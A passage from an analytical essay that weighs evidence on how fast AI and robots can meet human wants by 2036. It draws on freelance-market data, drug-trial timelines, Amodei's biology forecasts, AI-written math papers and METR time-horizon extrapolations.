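This was in 2023, more than two years before the best agent on the Remote Labor Index matched freelancers on even 3% of projects. The index leaves out much of the writing that ChatGPT did well, and clients may also have lower standards than the index's judges. Someone who used to pay $50 for a blog post may be happy with a worse one that is free. AI can therefore replace professionals at a task before it does the task as well as they do.

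The smallest jobs have continued to decline. Upwork's chief executive told investors that AI had reduced activity on contracts of $500 or less, IT Business Net reports. On Fiverr, another freelance marketplace, the number of active buyers fell from 3.3 million to 2.4 million in the year to September 2026, while spending per buyer rose 12.9% to $373. Multiplying the two figures shows that total spending fell 18%, from about $1.09 billion to $895 million, though IT Business Net takes the higher spending per buyer as a sign that the money hasn't vanished. AI may not be the only cause of the fall.

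Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They scored each freelancer's type of work by the share of tasks whose time a language model could cut by at least half without loss of quality. Photography scored 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80. They compared how demand changed after ChatGPT's release in higher-scoring and lower-scoring types of work. This method assumes that demand for both would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT.

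Contracts in the most exposed work fell by about 7.0% relative to unexposed work, and by 9.6% in the last four quarters. These figures probably understate the drop. To include freelancers with no contracts in a quarter, Siddiq and Zhang measured the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts. For a freelancer who had one contract a quarter, a 7% fall in that sum (from 2 to 1.86) is a 14% fall in contracts. The sample also leaves out anyone who had closed their account by March 2026, and people who had lost all their clients were presumably more likely to close theirs.

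Even a 14% fall is modest for work such as translation, which language models do well. It suggests that many clients still wanted a person to do the work, or at least take responsibility for it.

Clients also changed how they chose freelancers. In the work most exposed to AI, a freelancer's posted price predicted demand better after ChatGPT was released, while reputation, qualifications and self-description predicted it less well. Part of the decline in those three is automatic, because the method divides up total demand and total demand fell. That doesn't explain why price became more important, and Siddiq and Zhang also found that demand moved towards cheaper freelancers. Clients may think that a cheap freelancer with AI now does about as well as an expensive one.

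*Work at the Frontier*, a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork published on 10 November 2026, found that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of work and combining tasks in new ways. Fixed budgets for AI-related projects were about 52% higher than for other projects in the same line of work and month, while posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, according to MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026). On hourly contracts, freelancers recorded about 41% more hours on AI-related work in the first 90 days.

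The AI-related jobs therefore seem to be bigger rather than better paid. Upwork had announced in July that freelancers doing AI work earned 34% more per hour than those who didn't use AI. The 1.5% difference in posted rates suggests that much of that premium comes from the types of work in which people use AI, although Upwork's figure measures earnings, not posted rates. Both companies benefit if clients believe that AI creates work for freelancers. The study also cannot show that AI made any project larger, since clients with ambitious projects may be more likely to ask for AI.

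### Paid work correcting AI's mistakes

Some of the new work is fixing what AI has made. On the marketplace Freelancer.com, listings for correcting AI output rose by 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760, according to Guardian figures reported by Search Engine Journal. On Upwork, such jobs rose by 70% over a year. Graphic design was the most common category on Freelancer.com, followed by video editing, proofreading and writing.

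Clients often underestimate how long it takes to fix AI-generated images. One client offered Todd Van Linda, an illustrator in Florida, about $500 to fix 13 to 15 AI-generated pictures for a children's book, and expected each to take 15 minutes. At his rate of $65 an hour, that would pay for at least half an hour per picture, but he turned the job down. Nathan McConnell, a multimedia editor, spent two to three hours on each card of an AI-generated tarot deck whose figures had extra fingers and two left feet. At that rate, the deck's roughly 100 cards would take 200 to 300 hours.

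These cases show that an AI product can look nearly finished and still need most of the work. They fit the Center for AI Safety's finding that models produced attractive pictures of 3D designs that proved flawed on inspection. But correction work can grow even while AI improves. If people use AI three times as much and the share of its products that need repair halves, the amount of correction still rises by 50%. Judging the technology requires knowing the share of AI products that people have to correct, which the marketplaces' figures don't include.

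Freelancers disagree on whether such work has a future. The Australian writer and editor Kym Dunbar thinks much of the work of making AI text sound human will disappear within five to ten years. A Spanish graphic designer thinks AI will be as good as she is at designing logos and packaging in one or two years.

### Humanoid robots in factories

Humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage of use. At BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, Figure's robots lifted sheet-metal parts and placed them in a fixture for welding. Figure reported in November 2025 that the robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours over 11 months. That is useful work, at about 72 parts an hour, but a full-time employee would have worked more hours in those 11 months.

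The logistics company GXO began paying to use Digit, a humanoid robot from Agility Robotics, in a Georgia warehouse in June 2024. By November 2025, Digit had moved more than 100,000 plastic boxes there, an average of about 200 a day.

Both jobs involve repeating a few movements in a place the robot's makers know well. They are evidence that a humanoid can do a narrow task for months, which a video of one success can't show. We can't infer much from them about whether it could cope with an unfamiliar kitchen. And a company that only wants to move boxes can often buy a simpler machine with wheels.

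### Does the technology fall short, or do organisations lag?

One explanation for slow uptake is that the technology doesn't yet work well enough. Hayden Brown, who runs Upwork, told Semafor that clients' AI agents had been posting advertisements on the site to hire people for tasks the agents couldn't complete, without much success (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026, *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*). Correction work also supports this explanation, as do Epoch AI's trials, in which the best models finished none of 11 tasks to the organisation's standard.

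The other explanation is that the technology works and organisations are slow to use it. Brown said in the same interview that 63% of Upwork's clients named a lack of AI skills as the main obstacle to their plans. Upwork sells access to people with those skills, so she has reason to stress the point. But companies have often taken years to retrain staff and change how they divide up work, which gives her point some support.

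To find out whether firms make little use of AI because they are slow to learn what it can do or because it is not good enough, researchers could track how firms use one unchanged model over several years. This would be a better test than more surveys of how many firms use AI, since the numbers would be low under either explanation. If firms keep giving the same model more kinds of work, they must have been slow to learn what it could do. If use rises only when a better model arrives, the older one was probably not good enough. Developers often withdraw old models, but researchers could run this test with models that anyone can download and keep.

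Studying firms that have already reorganised around AI would also help. If they accept at least 95% of its work without correction while their competitors barely use it, the competitors are slow to adopt it. If even the most willing firms keep employing people to redo the work, the technology is not good enough. New companies would be especially informative because they have no old habits to change.

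On present evidence, what holds back the use of AI and robots differs by kind of work. For short texts and small design jobs, the fall in demand for freelancers suggests that AI already meets many clients' needs, and that clients who don't use it are often slow to change or prefer a person. For longer projects, the failures in Epoch's trials and the hours people spend fixing its work suggest that AI's limits are still a large part of the problem. Waymo's taxis do the job well where they operate, so they are few there because it takes time to build cars and get permits. Kitchens lack robots because none has been shown to do the work reliably.

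A prediction that a technology will exist can be right even if people are slow to adopt it. In 1970 AT&T launched a video telephone service called Picturephone in Pittsburgh. It worked, but it cost $160 a month and hardly anyone subscribed. Someone who had predicted in 1960 that video calls would exist within ten years would have been right, although most people didn't make one for decades.

Uptake can still be evidence, especially of whether a technology is dependable. If a machine is cheap, well known and easy to start using, but people who want the job done still avoid it after several years, it probably doesn't do the job well. Their avoidance would be little evidence of whether the machine had ever succeeded in a test, which is all that the weak version of the claim requires. Rapid uptake doesn't prove that a technology is dependable, since hundreds of millions of people adopted ChatGPT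 while it still regularly made things up.

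## Medicine, energy and other wants that need discoveries

Dementia and most advanced cancers have no cure, and nobody has shown that any treatment slows human ageing. Slow uptake cannot explain these gaps. Whether technology can meet such wants by 2036 matters for the strong version of the claim, and it depends on how much AI speeds up discovery and how long it takes to find out whether a discovery works.

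### Amodei's compressed century

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He has a commercial interest in this prediction because his company, Anthropic, sells AI. But he has also worked in biology and neuroscience, and he gives his reasoning in enough detail to check.

He counts the five to ten years from the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, not from today. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer. It works alone for days or weeks, as a smart employee would. It has no body but can control robots and laboratory equipment, and its owners can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

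Existing models meet part of this definition. They may already prove unsolved theorems, which is one of Amodei's examples, but the best of them failed all 11 of Epoch AI's office tasks. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be one to two years away or considerably further. If it arrives at the start of 2028, his compressed century would end between 2033 and 2038, which could be before or after the 2036 deadline. If it arrives after 2031, even his fastest forecast would miss the deadline.

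His prediction rests on three premises:

- About one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR.
- With far more talented researchers, these discoveries would come at least ten times as fast.
- Almost everything else in biology and medicine follows from them.

Amodei supports the tenfold speed-up by pointing out that the same few people often make several major discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Some discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so millions of AI researchers could work on hundreds at once.

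This evidence has other explanations. A scientist who makes one famous discovery gets more money and better students, which help with the next. Biologists worked out what CRISPR does in bacteria partly by comparing CRISPR sequences with viral DNA. Few of these sequences were available in 1990, so even a brilliant AI would have had little data to work with.

The prediction also depends heavily on the rest of biology keeping pace with major discoveries. Suppose major discoveries drive half of progress and come ten times as fast, while ordinary work continues at its current pace. If the two halves add together, biology moves 5.5 times as fast, and ten years bring 55 years of progress. But if every treatment needs a discovery and then ordinary work that now takes just as long, biology moves only 1.8 times as fast, and ten years bring 18 years of progress. To get 100 years of progress in ten,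 ordinary work has to speed up tenfold too.

Amodei thinks that AI could cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, but even a century of progress might not be enough for that. He notes that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 87% in 100 years, and a 95% cut would take 148 years. He expects AI to make Alzheimer's disease preventable, but says that existing damage may be very difficult to reverse. The father with dementia in the earlier example might therefore get no better even if Amodei is right.

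### What intelligence cannot speed up

Amodei accepts that intelligence alone will not be enough. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Researchers may lack data, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even a superb forecaster could predict them only slightly further ahead than is possible today. Human laws and habits slow progress, and the laws of physics set absolute limits.

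Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by inventing a cell test to replace an animal test. But because of them, he forecasts a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one, and he expects AI that builds better AI to speed up other sciences less than one might think.

The science writer Niko McCarty thinks the physical limits will matter more, at least at first. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty points out that copying a gene and putting it into cells takes up to a week, and that human cells divide only about once a day. Biologists can't reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli*, so they have to try it. They have studied *E. coli* more than any other microbe, but nobody knows what hundreds of its genes do, and an AI that had read every biology paper wouldn't know either.

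McCarty also doubts that AI will soon run laboratories without people. He quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. A robot would have had to notice an oily film on the dish without being told to look for it.

Amodei could answer that he is describing AI that invents better experiments, and McCarty lists several improvements it might work on. A bacterium from a salt marsh doubles every 9.4 minutes, compared with 20 for *E. coli*, so switching to it could save time. Cheaper DNA would also help. Its price fell from about $20 to $0.10 a letter after 2000 but stopped falling in about 2020. The two men differ mainly about the order of events. McCarty thinks biologists need faster experiments and better data before AI can be fully useful to them. If he is right, some of Amodei's five to ten years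 would be spent collecting data.

### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, which requires no experiments on cells. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 found existing solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which the keeper of a list of the problems had missed. An OpenAI manager had wrongly announced in October 2025 that the model had solved the problems itself.

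A year later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, in 372 groups. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous statement about how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain problems.

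The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Those 17 are 2.4% of the total, but the true error rate could be much higher. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. The independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings.

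Some of the papers are also hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He said that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, he would have put it in the bin. Other mathematicians will learn little from a proof that is correct but badly written.

Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. People still have to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem, but that is far less work than checking hundreds of pages of argument.

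Even an unreliable model is useful when its answers can be checked quickly. Suppose a model is right once in 1,000 attempts. If each check takes a second, it can test all 1,000 answers in about 17 minutes and keep the correct one. If each check is a month-long laboratory experiment, testing them one after another takes about 83 years, and testing them all at once takes 1,000 sets of equipment. Quick checks also make reinforcement learning easier, which helps developers train the next model.

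### An enzyme whose function nobody knows

Searching DNA databases is nearly as quick as searching for proofs, but finding out what a piece of DNA does takes much longer. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents searched more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in about 21 hours, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*. One agent noticed repeating DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. CRISPR also involves repeating DNA, and Amodei said the system might be a new way to edit genes.

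Nobody has shown that the CRISPR-like sequences Anthropic found edit anything. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reported in October that Anthropic's researchers did not know what the sequences do and had not published the work in a peer-reviewed journal. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing", while other scientists considered it early and incremental.

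Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had studied the same system for four years and found its main features more than a year earlier. The team had not published its findings but had shared them with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on those conversations. Anthropic denies training Claude on any user transcripts, and NDTV says there is no established evidence that the company used his work.

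If Mestre's findings did reach Claude, we can learn little from the case about whether AI can make discoveries. Otherwise, Claude independently found something a human team had also found, which would be impressive even though Claude wasn't first. Anthropic could help settle this by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's team made its discovery.

Either way, patients may wait a long time. Biologists first demonstrated CRISPR as a gene-editing tool in 2012, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in 2023. Anthropic's system is at an earlier stage than CRISPR was in 2012, because researchers still don't know what it does.

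### How long a drug takes

A new drug goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase I mainly tests safety in a small group, Phase II tests for signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing drug in a larger group. The trial and review figures below are averages for 2011 to 2020 from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade body. The lengths of the two stages before trials are 2010 estimates from *How to improve R&D productivity*, by Steven Paul and colleagues.

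| Stage | Average length | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---:|---:|
| Discovery | 4.5 years | – |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1.0 year | – |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 52.0% |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 28.9% |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 57.8% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 90.6% |
| Whole process | 16.0 years | 7.9% of drugs that enter Phase I |

The total is slightly longer than the "typical 10-15 year" timeline in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025), so the sums below may be a little pessimistic.

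If AI made discovery instant but nothing else changed, a successful drug would take 11.5 years to reach pharmacies instead of 16. A drug that AI designed on 1 January 2027 would finish Phase III in about March 2037 and reach pharmacies in mid-2038. It would narrowly miss the 2036 deadline even if a drug counts as existing once Phase III has shown that it works.

Doubling the success rate as well, from 7.9% to 15.8%, would save time by making researchers less likely to have to start again, though it would not make any successful drug arrive sooner. Suppose they test ten drugs for a disease at once, the drugs succeed or fail independently, and the researchers start again with ten more if all ten fail by the end of Phase II. Doubling the success rate raises the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds from 56% to 82%.

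| Assumption | A drug from the first batch | Average wait, including failed batches |
|---|---:|---:|
| Today's figures | 16.0 years | 24.9 years |
| Instant discovery | 11.5 years | 16.9 years |
| Instant discovery and double the success rate | 11.5 years | 13.0 years |

Together the two improvements would almost halve the average wait, but it would still be longer than ten years. These figures are probably too optimistic for dementia, because Alzheimer's drugs have failed more often than average and ten drugs based on the same mistaken theory would all fail.

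Doubling the success rate is a plausible assumption. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had finished Phase I passed, as did four of the ten that had finished Phase II. If drugs that passed at these rates then did as well as other drugs in the later stages, about 18% would win approval. But ten drugs is a small sample, and ten ordinary drugs would have about a one-in-three chance of doing at least as well in Phase II.

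### The most advanced AI-designed drugs

No AI-designed drug has yet won approval for a disease that doctors cannot already treat. The AI-designed drug closest to approval for any disease seems to be zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes it as designed with AI, though much of the software used simulates the physics of how molecules bind. The American regulator, the FDA, should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

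The drug clearly works. Its maker, Takeda, reports that about 70% of patients in its main trials had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that skin cleared completely in 33.4% of patients in one of those trials and 25.2% in the other, compared with about 1% on placebo. In a later trial, the drug completely cleared the skin of more than 2.5 times as many patients as Sotyktu, an older pill that acts on the same protein.

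But zasocitinib improves on drugs that already met the same want. Biologists knew beforehand which protein to block, and Fierce Biotech lists rival pills with similar results. The case shows that computers can help chemists design a better molecule once they know what it has to do.

Rentosertib is a better test of whether AI can make discoveries. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and that existing drugs can only slow. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to block, which nobody had linked to such scarring, and to design the molecule. Patients who took the highest dose for 12 weeks could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air on average, according to the company's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). This is promising because such patients usually get worse, but only 18 people were on that dose.

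The Phase III trial of rentosertib will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had taken the drug, and the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Insilico took only about 18 months to get from the target protein to the molecule, which it chose in early 2021. Testing the drug and winning approval would therefore take about nine years, roughly six times as long as designing it. Rentosertib could still arrive well before 2036, as could other drugs already in trials.

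### Fusion and the pace of building

Abundant clean energy depends only partly on new discoveries. Solar panels and batteries already work and have become much cheaper, so the main task is to build more of them. Fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, still needs discoveries. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but its lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

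AI can already help run fusion reactors. In 2022 researchers from DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory reported that a neural network had shaped the hot gas in a real fusion device by adjusting its magnets. But to learn how a reactor's walls hold up under years of neutron bombardment, somebody has to build and test them. ITER, an international reactor, is under construction in France. Its managers announced in 2024 that it would start research in 2034 and burn its full fusion fuel in 2039, though it will not generate electricity even then.

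Private companies hope to go faster with smaller machines, which would shorten each round of building and testing. But nearly everything would still have to work the first time for a fusion power station to be running dependably by 2036.

### Could drug trials be shorter?

On the drug timetable, Amodei mainly argues that trials take so long because most new drugs barely work. He has a point, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. Regulators also move faster when results are dramatic. They approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks a typical drug could take about a year from start to finish.

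The COVID trials were quick partly because the disease was so widespread that enough unvaccinated volunteers caught it within months. A trial of a pill to prevent dementia would have to wait for healthy people to decline, which takes years however good the pill is. Trials also need many participants to detect rare harms. To be 95% sure of seeing a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, a trial has to give the drug to about 3,000 people. If half of the 320 patients in rentosertib's trial take the drug, the trial could easily miss a harm that affects one in 100.

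Better simulations could help rule out bad drugs before they reach patients. The FDA announced in 2025 that it would begin replacing some animal tests with computer models and lab-grown human cells. But all such tests take only a year in the table, so ending them would save less than a tenth of the total time. To replace Phase II, a simulation would have to predict what a drug does in a whole patient, and McCarty's examples show that biologists cannot yet predict what a single gene does in a bacterium.

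AI can also speed up paperwork. Buntz reports Anthropic's claim that the drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the time it takes to write clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. But ten weeks is less than 2% of the time a drug spends in trials and review.

Regulatory reform could save years if it let doctors judge a drug by an early sign, such as a blood test, instead of waiting to see who gets ill. This worked in the 1990s, when the FDA approved several HIV drugs because they reduced the virus or strengthened the immune system, and such drugs turned HIV into a manageable disease. It went wrong in 2021, when the agency approved aducanumab because it cleared a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease, although its trials gave conflicting results on whether it slowed patients' decline. Its maker, Biogen, abandoned it in 2024.

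An early sign is only as good as the evidence that it predicts what patients care about. Regulators can allow a drug on to the market before that evidence exists, so an available drug may not be dependable. Ageing is the hardest case. Insilico reports that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six "ageing clocks", which estimate age from measurements of the body, but nobody has shown that lowering these readings makes people live longer. Amodei thinks reliable measures of ageing are perhaps what the field needs most. He also concedes that AI might double the human lifespan within his five to ten years without anyone being able to confirm it by then.

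The strong version of the claim depends heavily on how many attempts a cure needs. If powerful AI arrived at the start of 2028 and designed a dementia drug the same day, the drug would reach the end of Phase III 10.2 years later at today's average pace. Tests and trials would have to be only about 12% shorter to meet the 2036 deadline. If the first drug failed at the end of Phase II and researchers had to learn from it before designing another, the two rounds would take 17.1 years at that pace, and would have to go nearly twice as fast to meet the deadline.

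## Models of how fast the remaining gaps could close

Drug trials have a fairly predictable timetable, but nobody knows how soon agents will finish long projects properly or robots will handle objects without dropping them. Some forecasters extend past trends, some look for the step that will hold back the rest, and others ask whether AI will speed up its own development. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that progress by 2030 could plausibly continue at its current rate, slow down or accelerate dramatically.

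### How long until AI can do a year's work?

If a model's time horizon is *H*₀ now and doubles every *d* months, it will reach a longer horizon *H* after *t* months, where

*t* = *d* × log₂(*H* / *H*₀).

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about seven more times for a model to have an even chance of completing a year-long task.

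The published doubling times differ because they cover different periods. METR found that horizons doubled every 196 days over its whole series, which starts in 2019, but every 89 days from 2024. The writer Dror Poleg, who charts METR's later results, gives 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. Four months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the recent doubling time. The table starts from April 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview.

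| Success rate | Horizon in April 2026 | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At 4 months each | At 196 days each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 16 hours | 7.0 | 28 months (August 2028) | 45 months (January 2030) |
| 80% | 4 hours | 9.0 | 36 months (April 2029) | 58 months (February 2031) |
| 95% | 51 minutes | 11.2 | 45 months (January 2030) | 72 months (April 2032) |

The four-hour figure comes from Naam's version of METR's chart. The 51-minute figure is an estimate. A curve of METR's type passes through the other two points if the odds of success equal 16 divided by the task's length in hours. A 95% success rate means odds of 19 to 1, which correspond to a task of 16/19 of an hour, or about 51 minutes. The estimate assumes that the curve keeps its shape at high success rates, where a few flawed tasks can distort it.

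All six dates fall well before the end of 2036. Requiring 95% success instead of 50% adds only about four doublings, which helps explain why people who trust the trend expect dependable software so soon.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 15 months at the recent pace. An error of that size would move the dates in the table without changing the overall picture. An error in the doubling time would matter more because it affects every doubling.

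### If the trend bends

The sum assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of time. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% longer than the one before, seven doublings take 38 months instead of 28. If each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 21 months.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, explains why many people expect the length of tasks AI can complete to double faster over time. An AI that can plan and correct its mistakes well enough for a task of several weeks may need little further improvement to manage one of several months. But if each doubling took 10% less time than the last, infinitely many would fit into 40 months. That is impossible, so a forecaster who uses such a curve has to say where the trend stops.

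Doublings could also take longer. Some of the recent gains came from developers devoting a growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, and they can't keep raising that share for long.

### If the tasks are unlike real work

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that results on METR's tasks are almost no evidence about wider automation. He quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work: a computer can score all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize a single mistake or require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative sample of people.

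Naam estimates that the 80% horizon in real research work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's tasks would give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task times on people with general skill, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast.

A 33-fold gap is only five doublings, which would take 20 months to close at four months each. The gap would be much more serious if horizons in real work also grew more slowly, as Naam thinks they do.

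OpenAI's figures suggest that the pace of improvement depends on the success rate required. The November edition of its *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the company's agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. If we treat these as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fit the kind of curve METR uses, the 50% horizon rose from 54 minutes to 2 hours 21 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 17, doubling every 19 months.

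The 80% horizon would reach 2,000 hours in 2046 if it doubled every 19 months, or in early 2031 if it doubled every four months. Neither date is a forecast, because each curve rests on only two points and researchers may have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved. But the figures suggest that the length of task AI can do reliably, which the middle version of the claim depends on, is growing more slowly than the length it can sometimes do.

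A similar calculation isn't possible for robots. METR can run an old language model on new tasks, which gives it one series covering seven years, but robot researchers keep changing the robot, the tasks and the rules, so they have no long series to extend. It is only possible to calculate how fast robots would have to improve for the claim to be true. For Figure's robots to tidy, fold towels and make beds dependably by the end of 2036, their failure rate has to halve about every 3.3 years. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, the failure rate on written work halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, the robots would become dependable at these chores between 2033 and 2035, but nobody has shown that robots will improve as steadily as software that does written work.

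### How one weak step holds back a job

Moving house might take 20 steps, such as comparing removal firms, redirecting the post and closing the electricity account. The chances of getting each step right multiply, so an AI that does each step correctly 97% of the time gets the whole move right about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰).

The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this kind of multiplication in 1993. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, although thousands of other parts had worked. In his model, the value of the output is proportional to

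*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ,

where each *q* is the quality of one step, from 0 to 1. A single bad step spoils the good work on all the others.

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb applied the model to AI in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). When machines take over some steps, a worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. Good work on those steps also becomes more valuable. Suppose a careful person gets the last step right 99% of the time and a machine 90%. If the other steps all go well half the time, using the person raises the whole job's success rate by 4.5 percentage points. If they all go well 95% of the time, the gain is 8.6 points. Progress on most of a job can therefore strengthen the case for keeping a person on the rest, until a machine can match that person.

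Weak-link models deal with the amount of output, not its quality. Charles I. Jones used one to help explain why some countries are so much poorer than others. How much a weak link matters depends on whether another input can replace it, and if nothing can, the slow step limits output. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, contrast self-checkout machines, which can replace cashiers, with an autopilot, which makes pilots more valuable.

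Suppose a small builder spends four weeks planning each house and then 12 weeks building it. Software that made the plans instantly would raise output by only one third, and any further gain would have to come from faster construction.

Bottlenecks count more against the strong version of the claim, an age of abundance, than against the middle version. The middle version counts hours of work, so the four weeks of planning count if a machine can do them alone, even though few extra houses get built as a result. The strong version requires that people get what they want, so a machine that only draws plans isn't enough for a family that wants a finished house.

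### When partial automation is cheaper

Even if a machine could take over a whole job, a firm might prefer to automate only part of it. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) model this as a choice of how accurate the system should be. A more accurate system saves more labour, but each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last.

Suppose a firm pays people $200,000 a year to inspect photographs of damaged parcels. Suppose also that an automated system saves wages in proportion to the share of photographs it gets right, and that each halving of its errors multiplies its yearly cost by ten. Cutting errors from 20% to 10% raises the cost from $1,000 to $10,000 and saves another $20,000 in wages, so it is worth doing. Cutting them to 5% costs another $90,000 but saves only $10,000, so the firm stops at 10% and keeps some of its inspectors. If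 100 such firms shared the system, going from 10% to 5% would save them $1 million in total for the same $90,000, so they would do it.

Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 visual tasks. They used experiments on how accuracy grows with spending and a survey of 3,778 experts on how much accuracy each task needs. When each firm pays for its own system, they estimate that about 11% of the labour on these tasks, measured by pay, is worth automating, mostly through partial automation. Their estimate rises sharply when a whole economy splits the cost.

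The 11% figure is probably too low for today's frontier models, because their developers spread the cost over millions of customers. It also measures what is profitable, which the claim doesn't require, so the study is less direct evidence about the claim. It is still relevant because nobody will build the dependable version if the last few points of accuracy cost far more than anyone will pay.

### Checking and trying again

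The multiplication in the house-moving example assumes that a mistake at any step is final. In practice, an agent that books the wrong date can often notice and change it. Suppose that a check catches a share *k* of mistakes and the agent then gets one more try. A step that succeeds with probability *p* now succeeds with probability

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *k* × *p*.

| Share of mistakes caught | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
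|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 97.0% | 54% |
| Half | 98.5% | 73% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 93% |
| All | 99.9% | 98% |

This is a good reply to the simple version of the bottleneck argument, because an agent doesn't have to become much better at each step if it becomes good at spotting its own errors. It has to catch about 94% of its mistakes to complete the whole move successfully 95% of the time.

The reply works well for code and formal proofs, which a computer can test. It works less well when the checker misses the same errors as the agent, as the lenient AI judge in the Remote Labor Index trials may have done. Some mistakes also can't be undone even if the agent notices them, as when a robot drops a glass and it breaks.

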